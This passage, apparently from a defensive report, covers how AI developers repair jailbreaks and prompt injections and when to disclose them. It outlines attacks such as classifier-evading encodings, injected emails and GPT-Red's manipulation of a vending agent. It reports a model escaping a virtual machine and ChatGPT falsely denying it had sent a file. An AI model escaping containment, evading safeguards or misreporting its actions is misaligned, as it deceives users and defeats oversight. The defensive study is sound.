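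| Redesign the system | Months or more | A whole class of weakness | Depends on the design, and may even fall |

Suspending an account takes effect at once, and staff can do it before they understand the exploit. Other people can still use the technique, but suspensions can make new ones much harder to develop. Between May and August 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, towards the end, the testers triggered many moderation flags while developing a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing the jailbreak. Bans give less protection against someone who opens many accounts or gets a finished jailbreak from somebody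 else.

A pattern filter is an ordinary program that blocks prompts containing text typical of the attack. Staff can have one running within hours, but an attacker can usually get around it by rewording the prompt. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected developers to have blocked exact copies of well-known jailbreaks, so when they tested leading models for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, they wrote new prompts that used the same techniques.

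A retrained safeguard classifier can recognise a technique in new wording. Retraining takes time because staff need examples to train the classifier on and then have to check what else it blocks. Anthropic had its new classifier ready about two weeks after the Fable 5 report, but it blocked more harmless coding requests.

Staff can remove a permission or outlet as quickly as they can suspend an account if they switch a feature off, as Cline's maintainers did with their agent. Narrowing a feature takes more work. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's output and doesn't display images from outside addresses, which closes the kind of outlet that EchoLeak used. Google also asks users to confirm risky actions, but this interrupts honest users too, and people who see too many confirmations may approve them without reading.

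Repairs to the ordinary software around a model can also be fast. In July 2025, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Both flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, until the researchers combined the flaws with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

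Retraining the model is slower because it can change anything the model does, so staff have to repeat tests of its abilities as well as its safety. But every product using the new model gets the improvement. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, by filtering the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a modest amount of further training may restore what a model has unlearned. Much of the relevant biology is also useful for developing vaccines, so removing it would hurt legitimate researchers.

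### Turning one exploit into a family of variants

A developer that trains a classifier on a single jailbreak risks teaching it to recognise only that prompt. Staff can avoid this by using a language model to write variants. They show the model the original jailbreak and have it summarise the strategy, then apply that strategy to a different harmful request. After repeating this hundreds of times, they mix the results with ordinary harmless prompts and train the classifier to tell the two apart.

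*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each whole family after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a model that resists every jailbreak in advance. Attackers have adapted to and defeated many published defences, some within hours of release.

The researchers tested the idea on six published jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, they gave the defence a few successful attacks and generated 1,000 variants. They then measured how often new attacks worked with harmful requests that were not in the training examples. In a harder test, they also changed the strategy itself. For example, if the original attack encoded the request, the new one used a different code.

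The researchers compared five ways of using the variants.

| Method | How it works | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks | Very well on known strategies, much worse on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | Staff train an existing classifier further on the attacks | Best on both known and altered strategies |
| Embedding classifier | A simple program sorts prompts by numerical summaries of their meaning | Much worse on altered strategies than on known ones |
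| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt | Held up better on altered strategies than the pattern filter |
| Defensive text | The system adds a protective instruction to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered strategies, but gained little from more variants |

The classifier retrained with one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on known strategies and 93.6% on altered ones. The pattern filter cut the rate more than 15-fold on known strategies, so a developer could reasonably use it for the first few hours while training a classifier.

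Most of the classifier's success came from the variants. Without them, attacks worked 12% of the time, averaged over known and altered strategies. With all 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but generating more of them helped more.

The classifier caused few extra refusals, but the test was somewhat favourable because Peng and colleagues took the harmless training prompts and the prompts for measuring refusals from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. A new classifier might block more requests from users whose conversations differ from those in its training data, such as professional chemists.

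The researchers had also chosen the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker can see that a prompt no longer works and keep changing it, and might design an attack around the way the developer generates variants. Peng and colleagues say this needs more research.

Rapid response also depends on the developer discovering a jailbreak before it does much harm. It suits cases where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because staff may notice and intervene partway through. If one answer could cause a disaster, a fix the next day is too late, so the developer needs strong safeguards from the start.

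Developers have since applied the approach to prompt injection. They have also started generating the original attacks themselves, so they can train against techniques nobody has reported.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker as a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it was rewarded when an attack succeeded. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the Atlas agent would respond. It then uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection and tries again.

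The internal attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks that the current version fails to resist. After this discovery, it gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It also used records of the attacks to find weaknesses in its monitoring and in the instructions it gives the model. The announcement didn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI still advised people to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task didn't require an account, and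 said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI gave much more evidence for a later attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could avoid attacks by refusing to do anything.

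OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the attacker with human testers on GPT-5.1, using scenarios the attacker had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order another to sell for 50 cents and cancel a customer's order.

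OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of what it calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, since GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model, including GPT-5.5. But a model trained against one attacker may do worse against another. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says only that these attacks work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, which could still be far too often for an agent that handles someone's money.

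OpenAI also tested whether the training had made the model less useful, which was the right thing to check. It reports no loss of normal abilities and no general increase in refusals of legitimate requests, though these results come from its own tests.

### Google's continuous testing of Gemini

Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and in-development versions of Gemini. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) argues that developers must keep working on this problem, partly because agents keep gaining new abilities and reading new kinds of content.

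Google finds attacks through its own testers, automated attackers, outside reports and public research, and catalogues them. According to a summary on daily.dev, a tool called Simula expands each new attack into synthetic training data and has increased production of this data by 75%. Google uses the data to retrain its classifiers. It also trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions, and sets fixed rules for cleaning up web addresses and for which tools an agent may use in sequence.

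Google tests the defences with simulations of the whole product. The 75% figure measures how much training data Google can produce, which is useful for repairing flaws quickly but doesn't show how many attacks still succeed.

### When Anthropic rebuilt a safeguard

Sometimes a single exploit reveals a weakness that many other attacks could use. In 2025, Anthropic let government testers at CAISI and AISI test several versions of the classifiers protecting its Claude models. The testers received unprotected models, details of the safeguards and the classifiers' scores, which helped them see how close each attack came to succeeding.

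Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two different repairs. The testers found that certain false annotations could get a prompt past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a form the classifiers missed. Anthropic decided that blocking this jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured the safeguard.

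CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its entire safeguard architecture. Anthropic attributes the rebuild more to the class of vulnerability than to the severity of one attack. That is a better reason to rebuild, since a severe flaw with a simple cause may need only a small fix.

Anthropic didn't say in its announcement what it had changed, but its researchers later described a redesign that addresses the same kind of weakness (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so an attacker could make an answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. The new "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

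In tests, attackers sent about 695,000 queries to the old design and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found two in 226,000 queries to the new design, the exchange classifier. That is less than half the old rate, but the numbers are small enough that if the new design were no better, attackers would still find two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The search times also suggest that the new design is harder to break. Attackers took 100 hours to find the only attack on it that got harmful answers to all eight questions, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the old design.

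The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced, so the researchers added a less demanding one that screens every conversation and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. They later replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer. With these and other changes, the final system used less than one-fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier.

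The final version also refused fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had reported that the original system refused an additional 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The slowest kind of repair turned out better for users than a quick patch to the old classifier might have, because a patch could easily have added refusals.

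Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Outside testers can help with a redesign only if they get access early enough. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI would not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 until after its release. AISI could still find flaws, but Anthropic would have to fix them in a product people were already using.

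### Testing against attackers who adapt

The simplest test of a fix is to run the original attack again, but blocking it shows only that the fix stops that version. Staff should then try variants that nobody used to design or train the fix. Otherwise, if the fix is a classifier, the test may measure how well it has memorised its training examples.

The most demanding test uses people or models that know about the fix and are trying to defeat it. Giving them extra information, such as classifier scores, makes the test harder than most real attacks, but the developer would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. It also saves testers from spending weeks discovering what the developer could tell them.

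The Frontier Model Forum points out that staff need to test safeguards both separately and together. Testing each safeguard separately shows which one is weak, and testing the whole product can reveal problems in how the parts interact. In ChatGPT Agent, the two software flaws became dangerous only when CAISI combined them with a prompt injection.

### What a 99% block rate means

Developers often report the share of attacks that a repair blocks. If that share is 99%, as with the Fable 5 classifier, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when one success is enough, as when an agent leaks a password or a model gives the missing step in a weapons recipe. It matters less when an attacker needs many answers. Someone who needs ten, and has a 1% chance of getting each one on any try, should expect to make about 1,000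 attempts, which gives the developer many more chances to notice.

Suspending accounts can greatly improve the odds. Suppose that each blocked attempt also has a 10% chance of getting the account suspended. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. But someone with ten accounts has about a 62% chance of succeeding with at least one of them, almost the same as with 100 attempts and no suspensions. A block rate is therefore more reassuring when the developer can also stop people from opening new accounts.

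Real attempts are rarely independent. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than these figures suggest. Developers can show this by reporting how many attempts or hours a skilled tester needed, alongside the average block rate.

### Counting false alarms

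A classifier that blocks every request would stop every attack, so a block rate means little without the number of false alarms. Refusing 0.38% of conversations instead of 0.05% means 3,800 refusals per million instead of 500. If ten of those million conversations were real attacks, nearly all the refusals would affect innocent people even at the lower rate.

An average can also hide how much more false alarms affect some users than others. Suppose 1% of conversations are about biology and all the false alarms occur in those conversations. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all traffic then means that 5% of biology conversations are wrongly refused. A student might hardly notice, but a virologist who uses the model all day could find it nearly useless.

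Before a repair affects anyone, developers can measure how often it would block harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and counted the conversations it would have flagged. Staff should also test harmless requests that closely resemble the attack, because random conversations contain few of them. For a cyber jailbreak, these could include requests to repair known bugs.

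### Testing later models

A repair can stop working when the developer changes the model, the classifier or the tools. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which they rerun on each new version to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak testers find into a template for later tests. A template lets staff apply the technique to new requests, so a model can't pass just because it recognises the original prompt.

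The tests need to cover more than one subject. When FAR.AI tested SpaceXAI's Grok models, an expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that tested only biology would have concluded that the new model was safer.

Regression tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of its older prompt injection tests. Those tests can still show that a fix has stopped working, but they no longer distinguish well between two good models. Staff have to keep adding newly discovered attacks and run enough attempts to detect a fault that appears only occasionally.

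### How well current models resist attacks

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested four leading models with attacks built from 67 components, most of them adapted from published research and online communities. They created 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas.

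*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker with the testers' tools would have to spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. For models where the testers found none, it gives a minimum.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
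| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyber attacks alone, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools might have to spend much more, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

The counts for the weaker models may be too low. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed ones. However, the counts may also include answers whose instructions would not work, because the judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant but did not check whether the instructions would work.

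The test probably makes the two stronger models look more resistant than they are. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which they wrote in advance and did not adjust to a model's answers. They left out adaptive attacks because of the cost, although these can be particularly effective against well-protected models. They also tested ordinary chat rather than agents with tools. The result shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist cheap, widely available techniques. That resistance is valuable, but a determined attacker still has other options.

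More recent tests show that newer models still sometimes fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are its results for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

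Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, although nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

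These percentages aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's results. A successful attempt may produce only one harmful answer, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of a few percent in Gray Swan's tests and still have no known universal jailbreak.

Government testers have seen safeguards improve quickly when companies work on them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a team at AISI broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had still broken every model it tested. On one model, it needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get help with other harmful requests, which the developer had invested less in blocking.

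Davies found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and attributed most of the improvement to investment in classifiers and extra training. FAR.AI's results support this, since all four models were highly capable but their safeguards differed greatly. Timm and colleagues believe the best-protected models are the result of more than a year of repeated testing and repair. They argue that the developers of the less protected models could fix the flaws found in testing by adopting defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

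## When to publish and how much to reveal

While a developer works on a fix, it has to agree with whoever found the flaw on when to tell the public and how much to say. Publication can warn customers and let other researchers check the work, but it can also give attackers new information. The best timing depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how quickly the developer can fix it, and what users could do if they knew about it.

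### The timing trade-off

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw privately and the developer takes 90 days to fix it. Until then, anyone who finds the flaw independently can use it against people who have had no warning. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of finding it on any given day, the chance that they find it before the fix is

1 − 0.998⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. If the daily chance is 2%, they have about an 84% chance of finding it in time.

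An attacker who finds the flaw on day 89 can do much less damage than one who finds it on day 5. If q is the daily chance of discovery and T is the number of days until the fix, the average number of days for which attackers have the flaw is

T − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)ᵀ) ÷ q

With a 90-day wait, this is about 8 days if the daily chance is 0.2% and about 49 days if it is 2%.

Suppose the researcher publishes immediately, and the publicity makes the developer finish in 30 days. Attackers have the flaw for all 30 days, which is worse than 8 but better than 49. On these numbers, it makes sense to wait if the flaw is hard to find and to publish if it is easy to find.

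This comparison favours early publication too much, because it assumes that one attacker who found the flaw alone does as much harm as the thousands who might read about it. If each day of public exposure does ten times as much harm as a day when only that attacker knows, waiting is better in both cases. But the comparison also ignores that people can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. For example, an employee who hears that an assistant leaks email can disconnect the mailbox the same day.

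A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the researcher stays quiet at first and the developer knows when the researcher will publish. If the developer believes the researcher will publish on that date, the fix usually comes first, as it did in more than 95% of Project Zero's cases. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this as a choice by a planner acting in the public interest, who sets a protected period for the vendor to release a patch. The length of the period affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed. A developer with too little time might block one prompt and leave the rest of the technique working.

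A patch for ordinary software can also reveal the flaw it fixes. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) points out that when one vendor releases a fix, others can examine it and may discover that a second vendor's product has the same flaw. Outsiders can't examine a server-side fix this way, although an attacker may notice that a method has stopped working. A company that hosts its own model can therefore fix a flaw and delay publication with less risk that the fix will reveal it.

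### Evidence from software

The best-known evidence that publicity makes vendors act comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combines records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and uses a hazard model to estimate how likely a vendor is to release a patch at each moment, given that it hasn't released one yet.

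Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, raising a constant daily chance of release from 1% to 2.5% would cut users' average wait from 100 days to 40. They also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. A second public data set gave consistent results.

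Publication was not random, so other differences between the flaws could explain part of the effect. The Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data from 2001 to 2003 as survival curves, which show the share of flaws that remain unpatched over time. The curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Simple curves can mislead, because people may be more willing to publish flaws that a vendor is already neglecting. A hazard model can adjust for recorded differences, such as severity, but not for a finder's private impression that a vendor was stalling.

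The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its exact size, and Project Zero's success with deadlines supports it. But the study measured how vendors responded, not how much harm attackers did. Publication could lead to a faster patch and still increase harm if it attracts enough attackers before the patch arrives.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Arora and colleagues could record the date a vendor released a patch, but a jailbreak may have no such date. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 still misses a small share of attempts that use Amazon's technique, and people could disagree about whether that counts as fixed. If a researcher and a developer want to tie publication to a fix, they first have to agree on a test, such as a maximum attack success rate on variants left out of training.

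Customers can also do less with a warning about a chatbot than with one about ordinary software. When a vendor announces a software flaw, customers can install the patch or switch the program off. If someone discovers how to get weapons instructions from a chatbot, its other users can't protect the possible victims. Publication can still put pressure on the developer and help researchers, but the argument that it lets users protect themselves applies mostly to attacks on users, such as prompt injection.

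A published jailbreak also takes less skill to use than a published software flaw. An attacker who reads a brief notice about a software flaw may still have to find it in the code and write a working exploit, while someone who reads a jailbreak prompt may only have to paste it. This makes it much more dangerous to publish a full jailbreak than to announce that one exists.

If a developer has published a model's weights, no embargo, however long, can protect the copies people have downloaded, so the finder has to decide whether the details will ever be safe to publish.

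Vendors in the study responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC disclosed than to other flaws. The coordinator's involvement may have sped them up, or CERT/CC may have chosen flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. If its involvement did help, people who report jailbreaks are at a disadvantage, because most of them deal with the developer alone.

### When AI can find the same flaw

Independent discovery has probably become much more likely since 2003, at least for ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 Stanley, the open-source maintainer whose projects were overwhelmed with reports, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model (quoted in Walton, 2026). One reply on the same mailing list went further and argued that maintainers should treat such flaws as "already publicly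 known" (Openwall, 2026). According to Coopersmith (2026), other maintainers who were similarly overwhelmed, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree.

A model won't always give similar results to people who ask similar questions, because its answers vary and an attacker has to point it at the right code. But attackers can repeat a search cheaply, so a flaw that a public model finds in a few minutes probably deserves a very short embargo. A flaw that only a restricted model could find, after a long search, may stay secret until public models can find it too.

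Stanley also worried that companies might train their models on users' conversations, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw could inadvertently help another user find it. Stanley therefore thought maintainers should avoid language models while working under an embargo. Walton liked Anthropic's suggestion that models could help sort reports and draft patches, provided a project has thorough tests. Maintainers can get much of this help without the risk by running a model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the intrusion into its systems.

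Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it has been giving maintainers 90 days. For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, it aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch appears.

Shorter deadlines leave attackers less time to find a flaw on their own, but they only help if somebody can fix it in time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for only about 12% of those flaws. Some maintainers had probably received their reports only recently, so the final share will be higher. Even so, a 30-day deadline could leave many users with a published flaw and no patch. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by suggesting patches where it can and agreeing with maintainers on how many reports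 to send at a time.

Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article that calls for faster repair, better coordination of patches and investment in automated fixes. These measures are a better response than changing disclosure deadlines alone, because faster repair shortens the time systems stay vulnerable, whatever the publication date.

### Five timelines

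The table compares four attacks on AI products with the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. A dash means there is no confirmed date or identifier.

| Exploit | Developer knew | Fixed | Published | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | By 30 August 2023 | Before publication | 28 November 2023 | — |
| Theft of one layer from OpenAI models | — | — | March 2024 | — |
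| EchoLeak | By 9 April 2025 | Before publication | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Hidden outbound channel in ChatGPT | — | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | — |
| Fable 5 jailbreak found by Amazon | By 12 June 2026 | By 1 July 2026 | In outline, June 2026; Amazon's report remains unpublished | — |

The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data told OpenAI on 30 August 2023, according to 404 Media, and published *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) exactly 90 days later. They estimated that about $200 of queries had produced several megabytes of training data. They wrote that they believed it was safe to publish because OpenAI had patched the attack. 404 Media tried to repeat it and failed. The patch blocked the attack on the service most people used, but a reporter at The Decoder still got it to work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud service.

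Aim is usually said to have reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, which would mean the embargo lasted more than four months. The public vulnerability record shows that Microsoft reserved an identifier for the flaw on 9 April, so it knew of the flaw at least nine weeks before publication. Varonis waited about eight months before publishing CoSnitch.

A hidden channel in ChatGPT could send a user's messages and files to an attacker without warning the user. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) appeared 38 days after OpenAI finished deploying the fix. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, so the date Check Point reported the flaw would not show how long OpenAI had known about it. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

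The Fable 5 case reversed the usual sequence. Officials told the public that a jailbreak existed while Anthropic was still working on a response, but the details stayed private. Nobody had agreed on a publication date, because the government's order forced the disclosure.

These five cases can't show how long developers usually take, because researchers and journalists tend to write about unusually interesting attacks. They also can't show how often finders stay silent.

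### From a sealed record to a full recipe

The finder and the developer can publish some details of an exploit and withhold others. The table lists the main options, from least detail to most.

| Level of detail | What readers learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed record | That someone has written down a finding | Anthropic's hashes for flaws it has not yet described |
| Existence | That someone has found and reported a bug | A one-line record after a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
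| Type and effect | What an attacker could achieve | Microsoft's vulnerability record for EchoLeak |
| Mechanism | Which part failed, and how | Check Point's article on ChatGPT's hidden channel |
| Full recipe | Enough to repeat the attack | The 2023 paper on ChatGPT's training data |

Anthropic records a finding without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a string calculated from a private document that describes the flaw. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that if the company later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or that the maintainer had heard about it.

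In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a test in which a researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain whatever runs inside it. The model escaped three times, twice by using bugs that nobody had labelled as security problems. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure, the one-line record of what happened to the findings was "bug has been reported." That may be enough while maintainers work on a fix, but users can't tell from it whether they need to do anything.

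Microsoft's record for EchoLeak is slightly more useful, with one sentence explaining that an attacker could inject commands into Copilot and obtain information over a network. Aim chose to explain the whole chain of failures after Microsoft had fixed the original vulnerability. Its account let other researchers, as well as attackers, look for similar weaknesses in Copilot.

At the most detailed end of the scale, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the prompting strategy and includes a full transcript of a successful attack. This let other scientists check the result and companies test their own models. The researchers' case for publishing this much detail depended on OpenAI's patch, so the route The Decoder found matters.

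A researcher can also publish a method while withholding some of what it revealed. Carlini and colleagues describe how to recover a layer of a model for under $20. Their abstract gives the internal width of two small OpenAI models but not that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also recovered. Withholding such a detail does little to hinder other researchers if they can test the method on other models.

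Disclosure can also vary by audience, because someone who has to repair a flaw usually needs far more detail than a newspaper reader. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened its confidentiality rules for partners that use its Mythos model to find software flaws. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that these partners may now share their findings with security teams elsewhere, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms.

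For most serious jailbreaks, a developer could publish which models were affected, what kind of technique worked, how often it succeeded and when it was fixed. Customers could then compare products, and researchers could see which defences had failed. The exact prompt would help customers and researchers much less, and it is the part attackers most want.

### Silent fixes and CVEs

A company that hosts its own model can repair a flaw without telling anyone. The main practical argument for not disclosing it is that customers have nothing to install. System administrators use CVEs to find out which programs need patches, and thousands of entries that require no action would make the important ones harder to spot.

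OpenAI largely follows this reasoning. It can assign CVEs for flaws in its own products, but says it will generally not reserve one for a server-side issue (OpenAI, 2025). It assigns them mainly for software it distributes, such as programs people install on their computers, and only for important flaws that an attacker could exploit. The policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's normal internal security work, and excludes jailbreaks.

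Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE, although customers didn't have to install anything. The record has a tag for services that exist only on the provider's computers, so the CVE system can accommodate such flaws, but it fits them awkwardly. The affected version is listed only as a dash, and the record doesn't include the dates when Copilot became vulnerable and when it was fixed.

Customers sometimes need to know when a flaw was exploitable, because a server-side fix stops future theft but can't recover data that an attacker has already taken. If a hospital had used ChatGPT to analyse patients' files, its staff would want to know when the hidden channel was open, which accounts were exposed and whether OpenAI had searched its logs for signs of theft. They would probably not have noticed the leak. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT told the user that it hadn't sent the uploaded file anywhere,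 even as the attacker's server was receiving information from that file.

That flaw was fixed server-side and OpenAI had already found it internally, two features that its policy generally excludes. Without Check Point's article, users might never have heard about it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes another Check Point finding, in which a shared internal service could let an attacker in one account reach data in another. OpenAI fixed that flaw too. Outsiders can't judge how often a company exposes its customers to such flaws if they learn only about the ones that independent researchers choose to publish.

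A company should announce any flaw that could have let one person take another's data, whoever found it, but it need not publish an entry for every small server-side repair. A CVE would make the announcement easier to find and cite. In the entry, the company should also give the vulnerable period and say whether it checked for past exploitation. Microsoft publishes entries for hosted products, which shows that doing so is workable. SANS notes that government guidance on disclosure programmes, published in July 2026, is meant for online service providers as well as software manufacturers.

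CVEs are a poor match for most jailbreaks. A CVE entry normally identifies a flaw in a particular product, while one jailbreak may work partly on a dozen models and stop working when a developer changes a classifier. A separate public register could record which models are affected and when they were tested, without forcing this information into fields designed for software versions.

### Transluce's two sets of rules

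Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets rules for when it publishes in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, 2026). The policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from what it calls behavioural flaws.

Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely regarded as undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and has a feasible, specific technical fix. Most of these are conventional software flaws, but Transluce includes a small number of severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. It will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, but may agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

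Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, which include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The distinction makes sense because many behavioural flaws can cause harm without an attacker. If a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person's delusions, it may already be harming users, and a public warning could lead some to choose a safer product. Keeping quiet for 60 days would protect the company's reputation more than its customers. Transluce also points out that some of these flaws are unsolved scientific problems, which no developer could fix within an embargo.

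For both kinds of flaw, advance notice also gives the developer a chance to spot mistakes in the study, such as an outdated model or a wrong setting. Transluce could send the developer its results a few days early without promising to delay publication.

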